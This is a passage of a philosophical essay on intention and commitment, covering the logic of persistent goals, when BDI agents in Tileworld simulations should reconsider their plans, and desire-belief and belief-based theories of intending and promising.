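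Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, gave a logical account of this, which they offered both as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Its central notion is a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, who write CHOOSE where Cohen and Levesque wrote GOAL, agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* when:

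```
(P-GOAL x p)  ≡  (CHOOSE x (LATER p))
                 ∧ (BEL x ¬p)
                 ∧ [BEFORE ((BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p))
                           ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]
```

Here *p* stands for a statement, such as "the man is home". BEL *x* means the agent believes *x*. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □¬*p* means *p* will never be true. LATER *p* means *p* is false now but will become true. BEFORE *a* *b* means that if *b* ever happens, *a* happens first.

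In words, the man has chosen to get home later, and he believes that he isn't home yet. He can't give up that choice until he believes either that he is home or that he never will be. Cohen and Levesque then define intending an action as having a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that one was about to do it. A man who means to go to San Francisco but boards the wrong plane and lands there by luck hasn't done what he intended in this sense.

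This commitment is very stubborn. Suppose the man wanted to be home on Monday for his daughter's recital, and he hears on Saturday that the school has cancelled it. Under the definition, he still can't drop the goal of being home, because he isn't there yet and can still get there. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent like this "fanatically committed".

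Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a weaker commitment, which depends on a reason. If *q* is the statement that there is a recital on Monday, the man may now drop his goal of getting home when he comes to believe *q* is false. This adds "∨ (BEL *x* ¬*q*)" to the conditions for dropping the goal. The reason may also be another person's intention. His wife can plan to meet the plane on condition that he intends to be on it, and stay at home if she learns that he no longer does. Cohen and Levesque used this idea to sketch how commitments between people work.

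The weaker definition is more realistic, but its strength depends entirely on the choice of *q*. If *q* is "there is a recital on Monday", the man will keep his goal through a rainy weekend and a tempting invitation. But if *q* is "I still feel like going home", he will keep it only about as long as his mood lasts, and the definition no longer separates a commitment from a passing desire.

Munindar Singh's well-known 1992 objection concerns a theorem that Cohen and Levesque derived from the original definition. Suppose a man has a persistent goal that his lost ring will be back in its drawer. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal forever, so he will eventually drop this one. He may drop it only after coming to believe that the ring is back or that it never will be. If he never loses hope, he must at some point come to believe that the ring is back. If he is also never wrong when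 he believes this, the ring will be back in the drawer, even if he has done nothing to find it.

Creel and colleagues try to repair the theory by assuming that agents don't procrastinate forever. The agent must eventually have a plan of action that he believes will now achieve the goal, unless he comes to believe the goal is impossible before dropping it. The ring may then turn up because he searches for it. Singh's objection also bears on whether the reasoning side of commitment is enough. The original definition describes how an agent holds on to a goal and when it may let go, but an agent could satisfy that definition without acting, so Creel and colleagues had to add the link with action separately.

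Singh also pointed out that, under the original definition, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A man who has just rung an alarm can't have a persistent goal of having just rung it, because that goal would require him to believe that he hadn't. Creel and colleagues reply that he intends each ring to have a different result, since the second warns whoever is within earshot when it sounds. Their definition therefore ties an intended action to an expected outcome.

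### When a committed agent should reconsider

Cohen and Levesque's definitions specify when an agent may drop a goal, but an agent also has to decide when to consider dropping it. Bratman discusses a man who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert. If he comes to believe he can't go to the theatre, he has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what he believes he can't do. If he learns of another reason to go, he can carry on. The difficult cases lie between these, such as when he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Bratman calls such news a "prima facie trigger", meaning that it gives some reason to reconsider, which other considerations may defeat.

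Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems desirable given what the agent now believes. On that view, the man has no general reason to stick to his theatre plan once his beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks Davidson overlooks the drawbacks of reconsidering, which takes time. The man may also have booked a table near the theatre and asked a friend to join him, and if he reopens the question, he will have to think about those arrangements too.

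Suppose a man who plans to go to the theatre would switch to hearing a quartet if he stopped to think. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the gain from switching outweighs the time and effort of thinking again. If the quartet is only slightly more attractive, he may do better to walk into the theatre. So it can be reasonable to carry out a plan even if it would have been reasonable to drop it after reconsidering.

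An agent can't work out each time whether reconsidering a plan would be worthwhile, because working that out takes more thinking. Bratman says people mostly rely on habits instead. A good habit leads them to reconsider a plan when that is worthwhile and otherwise to carry on with it, though no habit will get this right every time.

### Bold and cautious agents in a changing grid

A programmer can give an artificial agent such a habit as an explicit rule and measure how well it works. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world to test this. A robot moves around a square grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. It earns points for each hole it fills, and new holes appear while it works. Pollack and Ringuette could adjust both the robot and the world, and they expected the best way of managing plans to depend largely on what the world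 was like.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole just by walking to it. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes the three kinds of agent they compared. A "bold" agent never reconsiders until it has finished its plan, a "cautious" agent reconsiders at every clock tick, and a third kind reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, but the cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

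The experiment shows that neither policy is best everywhere, even with the same task and scoring. It doesn't show how stubborn a person should be, since the grid contains little of what makes human plans worth keeping, such as friends who have made arrangements around them. Cariani objects to the policies themselves because the passage of time isn't normally a reason to reconsider, whereas a change in the world or in the agent's desires may be. Kinny and Georgeff, however, also tested agents that replanned in response to events. Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold" for an agent that never changes its plans.

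The 1988 design by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, which later writers call IRMA, suggests another approach. By default, an IRMA agent filters out every option that conflicts with its plans. A separate filter override can let such an option through for deliberation. The override has to take much less computation than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override will therefore make mistakes, letting through some options that the agent goes on to reject and blocking others that the agent would have chosen.

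Pollack and Ringuette gave their Tileworld agent a simple override. It reopens the question when a new hole is worth more than the current one by some fixed number of points. The deliberation that follows can use a fuller estimate of a hole's value:

```
likely value  =  points / (distance from agent to hole
                           + 2 × distance from hole to each tile needed)
```

Suppose the agent is heading for a 10-point hole four steps away, which needs two tiles that lie one and two steps from it. The hole's likely value is 10 / (4 + 2 + 4), or 1. Now an 18-point hole appears sixteen steps away, and its two nearest tiles are four and six steps from it. If the override has a threshold of five points, the eight-point difference makes the agent reconsider. But the new hole's likely value is only 18 / (16 + 8 + 12), or 0.5, so the agent keeps its plan.

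Next, a 9-point hole appears one step from the agent, and the single tile it needs is one step from the hole. Its likely value is 9 / (1 + 2), or 3, far higher than that of the agent's current target. But it scores one point less than the target, so an agent whose override compares only points filters it out.

### Checking only what costs almost nothing to check

Cariani points out that solving this problem by comparing the overall desirability of the two options would defeat the purpose of the override, because the comparison would take the agent about as much work as deliberating. He also criticises a proposal by Martijn Schut and colleagues, whose agent compares its distance from the intended hole with a rough estimate of the value of deliberating. The estimate uses the agent's average distance from other places on the board and the number of new holes. Cariani doubts that these quantities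 are good guides to what matters, since they leave out how many points the holes are worth.

His own proposal starts from the factors that make an option desirable, which he calls its determinants. In Tileworld these include points and distance. Some determinants are available to the agent at almost no cost, and Cariani calls these "known". An agent should reopen its plan when a conflicting option is sufficiently better on at least one of them:

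```
dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan)  >  τᵢ
```

Here *dᵢ* is how well an option does on determinant *i*, and *τᵢ* is the threshold for that determinant. Suppose the agent treats nearness as a determinant, with a threshold of two steps. The 9-point hole is three steps nearer than the current one, so the agent now reconsiders. A rule based only on points is a special case of Cariani's.

The rule also applies easily to people. In one of Cariani's examples, someone has booked a train and hotel to see a Broadway musical in New York when one of their favourite artists announces a show in the Washington area. They know at once how much they like the artist, and this may be enough to make them reconsider. Only then do they need to work out whether they can cancel the hotel and sell the theatre tickets. They may well decide that changing plans isn't worth the trouble and still go to New York.

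Cariani compares a new option only with a plan that answers the same question. The show and the musical are rival answers to "What shall I do that weekend?" The agent doesn't need the override for an option that answers an unsettled question, because the agent can consider that option when the question comes up.

No one has yet shown that this rule works better than its rivals, and Cariani himself says it needs testing in simulations. The rule can also miss good opportunities, because an option that is slightly better in five ways may be much better overall and still fall below every threshold. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these options but make the agent deliberate more often. The right setting presumably depends on how fast the world changes and how many resources deliberation uses, as the results with bold and cautious agents suggest.

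### Why an abandoned plan may still have controlled conduct

All these accounts allow a committed agent to depart from its plan. The man in the hotel may learn on Sunday at noon that his wife has to fly out to his city that evening, and decide to stay. Where he is on Sunday night then won't match what he said on Thursday. But his plan to leave still controlled some of what he did before he changed his mind. He turned down the dinner invitation for Sunday evening and booked a cab, and he would have done neither if he had planned all along to stay until Monday.

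A departure from the plan is therefore weak evidence against control until one knows how it came about. It helps to check whether anything relevant happened just before the change and what the man did afterwards. If he reconsidered, he will normally revise the plans that depended on the flight, for example by cancelling the cab and asking the hotel for another night. If the cab arrives at six and he is still in his chair with nothing arranged, it is more likely that he forgot or that his stated plan never had much influence on what he did. These signs aren't conclusive, since people who change their minds can also forget to cancel a cab.

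An agent that never departs from its plans in a changing world may be failing to notice changes. If the hole it is heading for disappears, a completely bold agent will keep walking to where the hole was, and its movements will match its plan perfectly. A more sensible agent would turn aside, and its movements would look like a failure to follow the plan, even if the plan had controlled every step up to that point.

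## The desire-belief view, on which a plan is one more desire

On the desire-belief model that Bratman rejected, the man's intention to fly home on Sunday is just his desire to be at home and his belief that the plane will get him there. If so, his plan differs from his other desires mainly in being stronger, and his wife should expect it to last only until another desire becomes stronger.

### Acting for a reason

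The modern version of this view starts from a 1963 paper that Davidson (2001) reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. He argued that an agent who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. He called the pair the agent's primary reason. Pro attitudes include not only desires but also moral views, social conventions and passing urges.

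The desire and belief must also cause the action. A cook might want a tastier stew and believe that sage would help, but add sage because he mistook it for parsley. He had a reason to add sage, but that reason wasn't why he added it. Davidson argued that "why" here refers to a cause.

On this account, the word "intention" needn't name anything beyond the agent's desire, belief and action. If we say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we are redescribing his churchgoing by giving his reason for it, not reporting a separate act of will.

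### Intending to do something and not having started

Davidson had assumed that intentions for the future would be easy to explain in the same way, but he later wrote, "I was wrong." He had overlooked what he came to call "pure intending". For example, a man may intend to trap a tiger before he has done anything that his reason could explain.

He also saw that the problem affects actions already under way. Someone writing the word "action" begins with the letter "a". While he writes it, his attitude to the rest of the word is hard to tell apart from his attitude to the whole word a moment earlier. So any action that takes time seems to involve something like pure intending.

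Davidson came to think that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bratman's objection. If the judgement is that the action is better than every alternative, nobody could choose between two equally good roads. If the judgement is only that no alternative is better, a driver could intend to take both roads.

Pure intending is less of a problem for the desire-belief view, since people have desires and beliefs before they act. But a defender has to say which desires and beliefs amount to an intention, because people want many things they don't intend to pursue.

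### Intention as a desire in the right position

Sinhababu says that a person intends an outcome if she meets three conditions:

1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would make her begin the behaviour without further reasoning about what to do.

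The woman who plans to drive to the archive wants to see some documents, and believes that driving there on Friday will probably let her see them. If she came to believe that it was Friday morning, she would set off. On Sinhababu's view, her intention is her desire to see the documents, which counts as an intention because she also has this belief and this disposition to set off.

Whether a desire meets the third condition depends on the person's other desires. A desire's motivational force is its strength multiplied by how much the person thinks the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose the woman's desire to see the documents has a strength of 10. She thinks driving would raise her chance of seeing them by 0.8, so the desire's force is 8. Her desire for a day at home has a strength of 6, and staying in would be certain to satisfy it, so its force is 6 and she intends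 to drive. If the strength of that desire rose to 9, she would no longer intend to drive, though she would want to see the documents as much as before.

The account allows people to intend what they think unlikely. A basketball player who shoots from behind halfcourt as time runs out intends the ball to go in. The account also seems to imply, against Bratman, that the player of the two linked video games intends to hit both targets. A defender can say that she isn't irrational, because she never believes she will hit both.

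Sinhababu's main argument for the view is its simplicity. Everyone agrees that people have desires and that desires move them and direct their attention. If these facts explain everything that intentions do, we don't need another kind of mental state. He is describing how human minds work, and he allows that people could build artificial intelligences whose intentions aren't made up of desires and beliefs.

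### Whether control is only a stronger influence

Bratman argues that even a man's predominant desire to go to the library at noon may fail to control what he does then, because he may still be wondering whether to go to a concert. Sinhababu replies that a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it does move people to act, and that Bratman hasn't said why this isn't control.

Tolvanen (2019, *Intentions in tension*) thinks this reply misreads Bratman, who had also considered beliefs. A man can have both the desire and the belief and still not regard the matter as settled. Sinhababu's third condition excludes this man, since he would reason further at noon, but it does so by definition. It picks out the desires that would win without more thought and doesn't explain why the thinking has stopped.

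On the desire-belief view, control is the influence that outweighs the others. The action still depends on the plan, because the woman would have driven to the coast if a desire to go there had won. The two sides differ over what happens when a rival desire becomes slightly stronger than the desire to carry out the plan. Suppose that on Thursday night her desire to stay at home rises from 6 to 8.1. On the desire-belief view, she then stops intending to drive. On the planning theory, she may go on intending to drive, because she is no longer comparing the two options. If people often carry out plans even after a rival desire has become slightly stronger, planning adds something to desire. But to find out, we would need to measure the strength of a desire without inferring it from what the person does.

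### Why plans last and rule out other options

Sinhababu divides the inertia of intentions into two facts. One is that people don't constantly reconsider their plans. He thinks this needs little explanation, because they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either.

A plan also keeps people from making other plans that conflict with it. Sinhababu explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. Suppose that at eight in the morning Mike has no desire to go to the library, but believes that by noon he will intend to go, and will go. He still won't plan to be somewhere else at noon. In the same way, he can't plan to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes that he won't be Pope then. People who intend to do something usually believe that they will do it, and this belief keeps them from making conflicting plans, as Mike's does.

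This explanation is weaker for people who doubt they will do what they intend. The forgetful man who intends to mail his bills on the way to work doesn't believe he will. So this explanation doesn't rule out his also planning to take a route with no mailbox, though he would surely see that the plans conflict. Tolvanen raises a similar problem and suggests that such a person may at least believe he will try.

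Michael Ridge (1998), in *Humean Intentions*, had explained inertia by adding another desire. As Tolvanen quotes his account, a person intends to do something if and only if:

- she desires to do it;
- she doesn't believe that doing it is beyond her control;
- she has no equally strong or stronger desire to do something else that she believes she would have to give up in order to do it, unless she believes that the other thing is beyond her control;
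- she desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do it unless new, relevant information comes to light.

Sinhababu thinks that the last condition misdescribes the experience of deciding. A desire directs attention to whatever bears on satisfying it, so someone who desired not to deliberate would keep checking whether she was deliberating, whereas most people just stop deliberating. A man with a free afternoon may also not care whether he thinks about his plan again, and Ridge would have to say that he therefore has no intention. Tolvanen adds that a stronger desire to deliberate might outweigh the desire not to.

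Sinhababu's explanation of how intentions feed into further reasoning is more convincing. Someone may know enough to work out how to enter his house without a key, but not work it out until he is locked out and wants to get in. Similarly, a man who wants to go to the library starts to notice ways of getting there. His desire combines with his belief that a certain bus goes there, and he comes to intend to take that bus. But desires also direct attention when people have no plan. On election night, partisans work out how many more votes their side needs, though they can no longer affect the result. So Sinhababu explains why people think about means, but not why someone who has decided to go has made a mistake if he never settles on a way of getting there.

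### What a stated plan reports

If intentions are desires, then a woman who says "I'm going to the archive on Friday" is reporting which of her desires would be strongest if it were Friday now. Her report may be true on Monday but still predict poorly what she does on Friday. Her plan should fail if that desire weakens, if a competing desire grows stronger, or if she learns that driving there won't get her to the documents she wants.

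Her colleague should therefore ask what kind of desire is behind the plan. "Stable intentions are made of stable desires," Sinhababu writes. A hungry man at a pie-eating contest may intend to eat three pies but lose the intention as the first one fills him up. Nancy Pelosi's intention to establish universal health care in America survived many setbacks because her desire for it didn't depend on her bodily state or on what was in front of her.

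His main example is Susie, who intends to break up with Robert tonight. She knows how he will plead and how blue his eyes are. When she sees him, she decides he is worth keeping, even though he steals her money to buy cocaine. She has learned nothing, but seeing him has strengthened her desire for him. A friend who heard her plan that afternoon should have given it less weight because Robert wasn't in the room. A planning theorist can reply, as Tolvanen suggests, that her intention may have had inertia while it lasted.

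A speaker may also announce a plan that goes against his strongest desire. Tolvanen describes a case from Alfred Mele in which Alan's strongest desire is to humiliate Carl at a party. Alan thinks this would be wrong and decides to resist, but his record suggests he has only a 25 per cent chance of succeeding. Traditional desire-belief accounts imply that he intends to humiliate Carl, and Mele takes this to refute them.

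Ridge replies that Alan does intend to humiliate Carl, and also has a second-order attitude opposed to that intention. He adds that if Alan did humiliate Carl, nobody would believe he hadn't intended to. But Tolvanen points out that Mele's claim was about what Alan intended before the party. Whoever is right, Alan's record is a better guide to what he will do than his announcement.

### When two desires are tied

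The view has more trouble explaining tied desires, such as those of the woman who picked Highway 280 over the equally attractive 101. Sinhababu says that when conflicting desires have about the same force, slight fluctuations can make people change their plans. His example is Tanya, who switches between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. The planning theorist can object that, on this view, the driver should waver like Tanya until she reaches the junction, so a friend who heard her plan on Monday could infer almost nothing about her route on Friday. Yet people who have picked a road seem much steadier than this.

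Tolvanen suggests that, on the desire-belief view, picking a road can bring a new desire to take it, and even a weak desire can break a tie. The view also doesn't have to explain why the agent picked that road, since Bratman thought such choices might have only a neurophysiological explanation.

But suppose she has told nobody about her choice and reopens the question at the junction. If picking 280 had given her a new desire for that road, she should now find it slightly more attractive. It seems more likely that she would still find the two roads evenly matched. A defender of the desire-belief view could reply that picking 280 gave her a desire not to reopen the question, but this is Ridge's fourth condition, which Sinhababu rejects. The planning theorist has the stronger argument here, because the desire-belief view can explain why the driver sticks to her choice only by adding a desire,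 and the main evidence for that desire is that she sticks to her choice.

### When the desire behind a plan has faded

Suppose a woman enthusiastically agrees in April to help clear litter from a river in November. When the day comes it is cold and she doesn't feel like going, but she goes anyway. The planning theorist says her plan has outlasted the desire behind it. A defender of the desire-belief view can reply that her enthusiasm has gone but she still wants to avoid letting the others down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that anyone who intends to do something wants to do it, in the minimal sense in which trying to get something shows that you want it. In this sense, someone who reluctantly does her duty wants to do it.

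The problem with this reply is that a defender can give it in every case. If whatever moves a person counts as her strongest desire, no plan could outlast the desire behind it, and the view would predict nothing about when plans fail. Tolvanen makes a related criticism of Ridge, who treats desires as little more than dispositions. Sinhababu's view is easier to test because he says that desires also direct attention and grow stronger when people vividly picture what they want. He should expect the woman to think about the other volunteers, and to become keener to go when she pictures them waiting in the cold. If she went without any of this happening, that would be evidence against his account. So far, both sides have relied mostly on imagined cases, and Tolvanen notes that most of these prompt intuitions in both directions.

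Some plans also seem to continue while the desire is temporarily absent. After a heavy dinner, a man intends to eat breakfast at seven. The thought of food now disgusts him, and if he came to believe it was already seven, he wouldn't eat. He fails Sinhababu's third condition, though he surely intends to have breakfast. A defender might change the condition to cover what he would do when seven o'clock came and he was hungry again. But the smoker who resolves on Sunday not to smoke at Friday's party may already have a faint desire to smoke there, which will be her strongest desire by Friday. The new condition would then imply that on Sunday she intends to smoke at the party.

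## The belief view, on which intending is believing that one will act

Sinhababu holds that an intention consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Philosophers called cognitivists instead give the main role to the belief that one will act. On their view, a woman who intends to drive to the archive on Friday believes that she will. When she tells her colleague her plan, she is telling him what she believes she will do, and he can ask how reliable that belief is.

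The belief view is easy to accept when someone intends to drive to the archive, but harder when a smoker who has relapsed four times says again that she is going to quit.

### Weak and strong cognitivism

Weak cognitivists claim only that nobody can intend to do something without believing that she will do it. Paul Grice defended an early version of this view in 1971. According to Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Grice held that a person who intends to act "wills" to act and infers from this that she will. Clark thinks she needs no inference, because she forms the belief in deciding to act. In his view, an intention requires a belief without being or including one, just as a planet must orbit a star without being or including that star.

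Strong cognitivists say that an intention is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, define intending to do something as believing, on the basis of reasoning about what is worth doing (practical reasoning), that one will do it. So Anscombe's student believes that he will fail the exam whether he is predicting it or intending it, and the two cases differ only in the kind of reason he has for believing it.

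The definition has to exclude things that people foresee but don't intend. A woman may intend to fly to Paris and believe that her flight will contribute to global warming, without intending to contribute to it. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that her reason for believing she will fly is that flying is a good way to get to Paris, but polluting isn't her means to anything, and she believes she will pollute because she has evidence about what planes do.

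They also insist that only reasons for doing something, not reasons for having the belief, can support the belief that one will do it. They can therefore agree with Kavka that the million dollars can't make it rational to intend to drink the toxin.

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, goes further and treats all practical reasoning as prediction. On his view, someone deciding what to do is using evidence about what she and others usually pursue to predict what she will do. If he is right, a speaker and her listener are both predicting what the speaker will do. One difficulty is that people can often predict that they will do things they have no reason to do. A man may know from experience that he will offend his host at a party, but this gives him no reason to offend her. Ratoff replies that such evidence counts as a reason only if it concerns what the man will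 pursue as an end, or do as a means to an end, and only if he will do so as a result of that evidence.

### How a belief can help to make itself true

Believing that one will do something may make one more likely to do it, whereas believing that it will rain has no effect on the weather. David Velleman based his version of cognitivism on this in *Practical Reflection* (1989). He starts from people's desire to know what they are doing. For example, a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why will usually stop until he remembers.

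Suppose the woman in Palo Alto expects to take Highway 280. If she found herself turning onto 101, she would no longer understand what she was doing. She wants to avoid that, so her expectation gives her an extra motive to take 280. She also knows that she tends to do what she expects to do, so once she believes she will take 280, she has evidence that she will. Before she decides, her evidence favours neither road, but whichever belief she adopts is likely to come true because she has adopted it.

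On this account, her belief is a forecast and also helps make her take the road. Velleman can explain why she sticks to 280 without supposing that she has come to like it better. She already wanted to know what she was doing, and that desire would have kept her on 101 if she had expected to take it.

Rae Langton's *Intention as Faith* (2004) raised the worry that this makes forming an intention a leap of faith, since the woman has no evidence for the belief until she has it. The smoker's desire to act as she expected also has to compete with her craving for nicotine. If that desire usually loses, believing that she will quit won't make her quit.

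Marušić and Schwenkler borrow Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. But they deny that intentions are beliefs that come true because someone holds them. On their view, the smoker is committed to making her belief true, and she makes it true by not smoking.

### The arguments for the belief view

People normally express an intention by asserting that they will do something, and an assertion normally expresses a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler infer that the intention and the belief are the same state. They also point out that "I intend to go to the party" sounds less definite than "I'm going to the party," just as "I believe it's raining" sounds less definite than "It's raining."

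Davidson suggested that saying one will act, rather than intending to, may imply believing that one will. A woman who tells a friend flatly that she will come is inviting him to count on it, so she ought to believe it. If she had kept quiet, she could have intended to come without believing that she would. Marušić and Schwenkler object that Davidson leaves people no way to express an intention, because whatever they say will express a belief instead. This objection seems too quick, since one sentence can express two states. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be expressing both a belief about the temperature and a wish that someone would shut the window.

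Another argument concerns how people answer questions about their own future. Suppose a friend asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He thinks about whether he would enjoy it, what it would cost and whether he ought to go, not about how many weddings he has attended, and then he says, "I'll be there." If intentions are beliefs, he has answered her question by making up his mind. Sarah Paul has proposed instead that people in Daniel's position decide to go and then infer from their decision that they will. That inference would be only as reliable as Daniel's record of carrying out his decisions.

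Cognitivists also appeal to what people know about their present actions. In an example Clark quotes from Kieran Setiya, a man who has no idea that his humming of Beethoven's Ninth is driving his wife crazy can't be driving her crazy intentionally. People also usually know what they are doing without watching themselves do it. A woman writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing. If her intention is a belief about what she is doing, that explains why she doesn't need to look. But she may know only what she is trying to write, since the chalk may have left no mark.

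Yair Levy's *Why Cognitivism?* (2018) examines the arguments for the belief view from expression, from self-knowledge and from the way people plan around their intentions, and concludes that none of them gives a good reason to accept it. Marušić and Schwenkler, who defend the view, claim only that it is the simplest explanation of the facts on which these arguments rest. In *Intention as Belief*, Schwenkler grants that a good enough objection could defeat the view even if every argument for it is sound as far as it goes.

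### The carbon copier

In Davidson's best-known objection, a man writes on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets, so that his pen marks every sheet, the lower ones more faintly. He presses hard, intending to make ten legible copies, but doubts that the tenth will be readable. If all ten are legible, he has made them intentionally, though he never believed that he would.

Marušić and Schwenkler reply that intentions and beliefs can both be partial, and in the same ways. An intention may be weak. Annie intends to go to a party but says that she may end up watching Netflix, so she only weakly believes that she will go. An intention may also be incomplete, because it has conditions that the speaker leaves out. They use a formula from Ferrero:

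```
x intends to [PRE P₁, P₂ … Pₘ] (φ IF C₁, C₂ … Cₙ)
```

Here *φ* is the action, the *P*s are preconditions without which the agent couldn't do it, and the *C*s are conditions without which she would choose not to do it. For a woman who intends to fly to Paris, one *P* might be that the airline isn't on strike, and one *C* that she doesn't have flu. If she fears a strike, her intention is the belief that she will fly if there is no strike, and she may believe that firmly.

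They treat a basketball player at the free-throw line in the same way. He is accurate but sometimes misses, so he can't rationally believe outright that he will score. His intention has the precondition that he doesn't shoot wrongly. Similarly, the copier would believe that he will make ten legible copies if he presses hard enough.

This works better for the strike than for the copies. If the tenth sheet comes out blank, the man has failed to do what he intended, but his conditional belief can still be true if pressing harder would have produced ten copies. The conditional belief also leaves out how likely he is to make ten copies, which someone who needs them for a meeting would want to know. A man who expects ten good copies and a man who expects four can both believe that they will make ten if they press hard enough.

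### Planning on an intention without believing in its success

The carbon copier example suggests that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. Velleman asks how anyone could then make further plans around the intention. Suppose a man intends to spend the weekend in Chicago but has no view on whether he will get there. It seems odd for him to arrange Sunday lunch there with a friend, and odder for the friend to agree.

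Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, considers several replies, including one from Alfred Mele. Mele imagines a basketball game with three seconds left and Joe Dumars's team four points behind. The players have a plan for this situation, but they expect it to fail. On his way to the foul line, Dumars forms a further intention to explain the strategy in an interview after the game. Mele argues that people can therefore plan on an intention that they don't expect to carry out. Alonso answers that Dumars can give the interview even if the strategy fails, whereas a man who plans to see the Chicago Bulls on Saturday can't go to the game unless he first gets to Chicago.

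Bratman replies that the man can make conditional plans, to see the Bulls if he gets to Chicago and to cook dinner at home if he doesn't. John Brunero suggests that people sometimes plan according to how likely they are to succeed. But Alonso wants to explain how the man can simply plan to go to the game, and he thinks Brunero doesn't say what the man then takes for granted. Decision theory might help explain this. If the man thinks he has only a 20 per cent chance of reaching Chicago, buying a ticket might still be worthwhile if he would love the game enough. But people plan all the time without making such calculations.

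Alonso's own answer is that the man can rely on being in Chicago without believing that he will be there. A climber who relies on a rope plans her descent on the premise that it will hold. Believing and relying both let a person reason from a premise, but they have different standards. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas reliance is correct if it guides the person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends. People can also choose to rely on something for a practical reason, while they can't choose to believe it for such a reason. On Alonso's account, a person is justified in relying on something only if:

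- she has some relevant end;
- she has good reason to think that relying on it is a means to that end;
- where the means will work only if the thing is true, she lacks sufficient evidence that it is false.

Suppose the man hears that airline workers may strike. He now believes neither that he will be in Chicago nor that he won't. He still wants to see the game, and he can't see it without planning to, so he buys a ticket. Alonso adds that the man may protect himself by buying a refundable one.

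Marušić and Schwenkler also say that a traveller who fears a strike won't book a hotel room that she can't cancel. They take this as a sign that people plan around an intention only as far as they believe they will carry it out. But the refundable ticket fits Alonso's account equally well, and it shows that people can plan on an intention while doubting that they will carry it out. So the planning argument doesn't establish that intending requires belief. A refundable ticket also shows the friend in Chicago that the man is relying on his plan. If he has paid a lot for a ticket that he can't return, he probably expects to use it.

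### Believing that one will act without intending to

The strong view also implies that nobody can form this kind of belief without having the intention. Sarah Paul offers a counterexample based on Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Thinking of her reputation and her children, Anna decides to end her affair with Vronsky, but her passion for him is so strong that she won't even try. Clark argues that she does believe she will end it, because if she doesn't, she will have been wrong about what she would do. Yet she doesn't intend to end it, because she was never really going to, and Clark says her friends would be amazed that she could believe she would.

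Marušić and Schwenkler doubt that Anna believes the break will happen, because she would probably give a different answer if V himself asked her, and she doesn't count on the break in her other plans. Clark replies that Anna shows no sign of uncertainty. He compares her to a man who believes he wants to be a lawyer but skips his law classes to play the guitar. The man's behaviour casts doubt on whether he wants to be a lawyer, but not on whether he believes he does.

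Anna's friends don't need to settle this. They know how she feels about V, so they should expect the affair to go on even if she is entirely sincere and has no doubts.

### Whether the rules for plans are rules for beliefs

Some cognitivists hope to use the belief view to explain why intentions should be consistent. Bratman describes a man who intends both to play basketball and to finish his paper, though he knows he can't do both. If intentions are beliefs, the man believes he will do each, and his irrationality would be that of holding inconsistent beliefs.

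Bratman (2009), in *Intention, Belief, Practical, Theoretical*, argued that such explanations fail because people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose a man intends to fly home on Sunday and believes that he won't get to the airport unless he plans to take a cab. He also believes, wrongly, that he has already decided to take one. His beliefs are coherent, but he has no plan for reaching the airport, so the rule he has broken must be about intentions.

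Marušić and Schwenkler accept that the rules for intentions don't derive from the rules for beliefs. But they think Bratman's theory commits him to a form of cognitivism, because he says a person's intentions and beliefs must fit together into a consistent model of the future. It isn't irrational to imagine rain while believing it is sunny, because what we imagine needn't be true. So if intentions must be consistent with beliefs, they argue, truth must be the standard for both.

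Bratman could reply that a plan may have to fit the facts because the agent can't use it otherwise, even if it isn't a belief. A shopping list isn't a belief, but one that comes to fifty dollars is a bad list for a man who knows he has only thirty, because he can't use it.

### Saying "I will" against the evidence

A smoker who has relapsed four times seems to be ignoring her evidence if she believes that she will quit. But if she doesn't believe it, it is unclear how she can sincerely say "I'm going to quit." *The Promising Puzzle* (2021) points out that if people should promise only what their evidence indicates they will do, they shouldn't make many of their most important promises, such as promises to stay faithful.

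Marušić (2013) argues in *Promising against the Evidence* that the smoker can rationally believe that she will quit. When an action is up to a person, her reasons for doing it partly determine whether she can rationally believe that she will do it. The smoker's health is a reason to quit, so it can also support her belief that she will. Her relapses show that quitting is difficult, but she can respond by trying harder or staying away from parties where people smoke. She would have to give up the belief only if quitting were impossible.

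The critics think she should say less. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) hold that responsible people who recognise a significant chance of failure usually promise only to try. In their example, a friend promises to try to pick you up from the railway station at five. You may be unimpressed and prefer to take a taxi, but he has at least warned you that he might not come. On this view, it is irresponsible to make a promise that really goes against the evidence.

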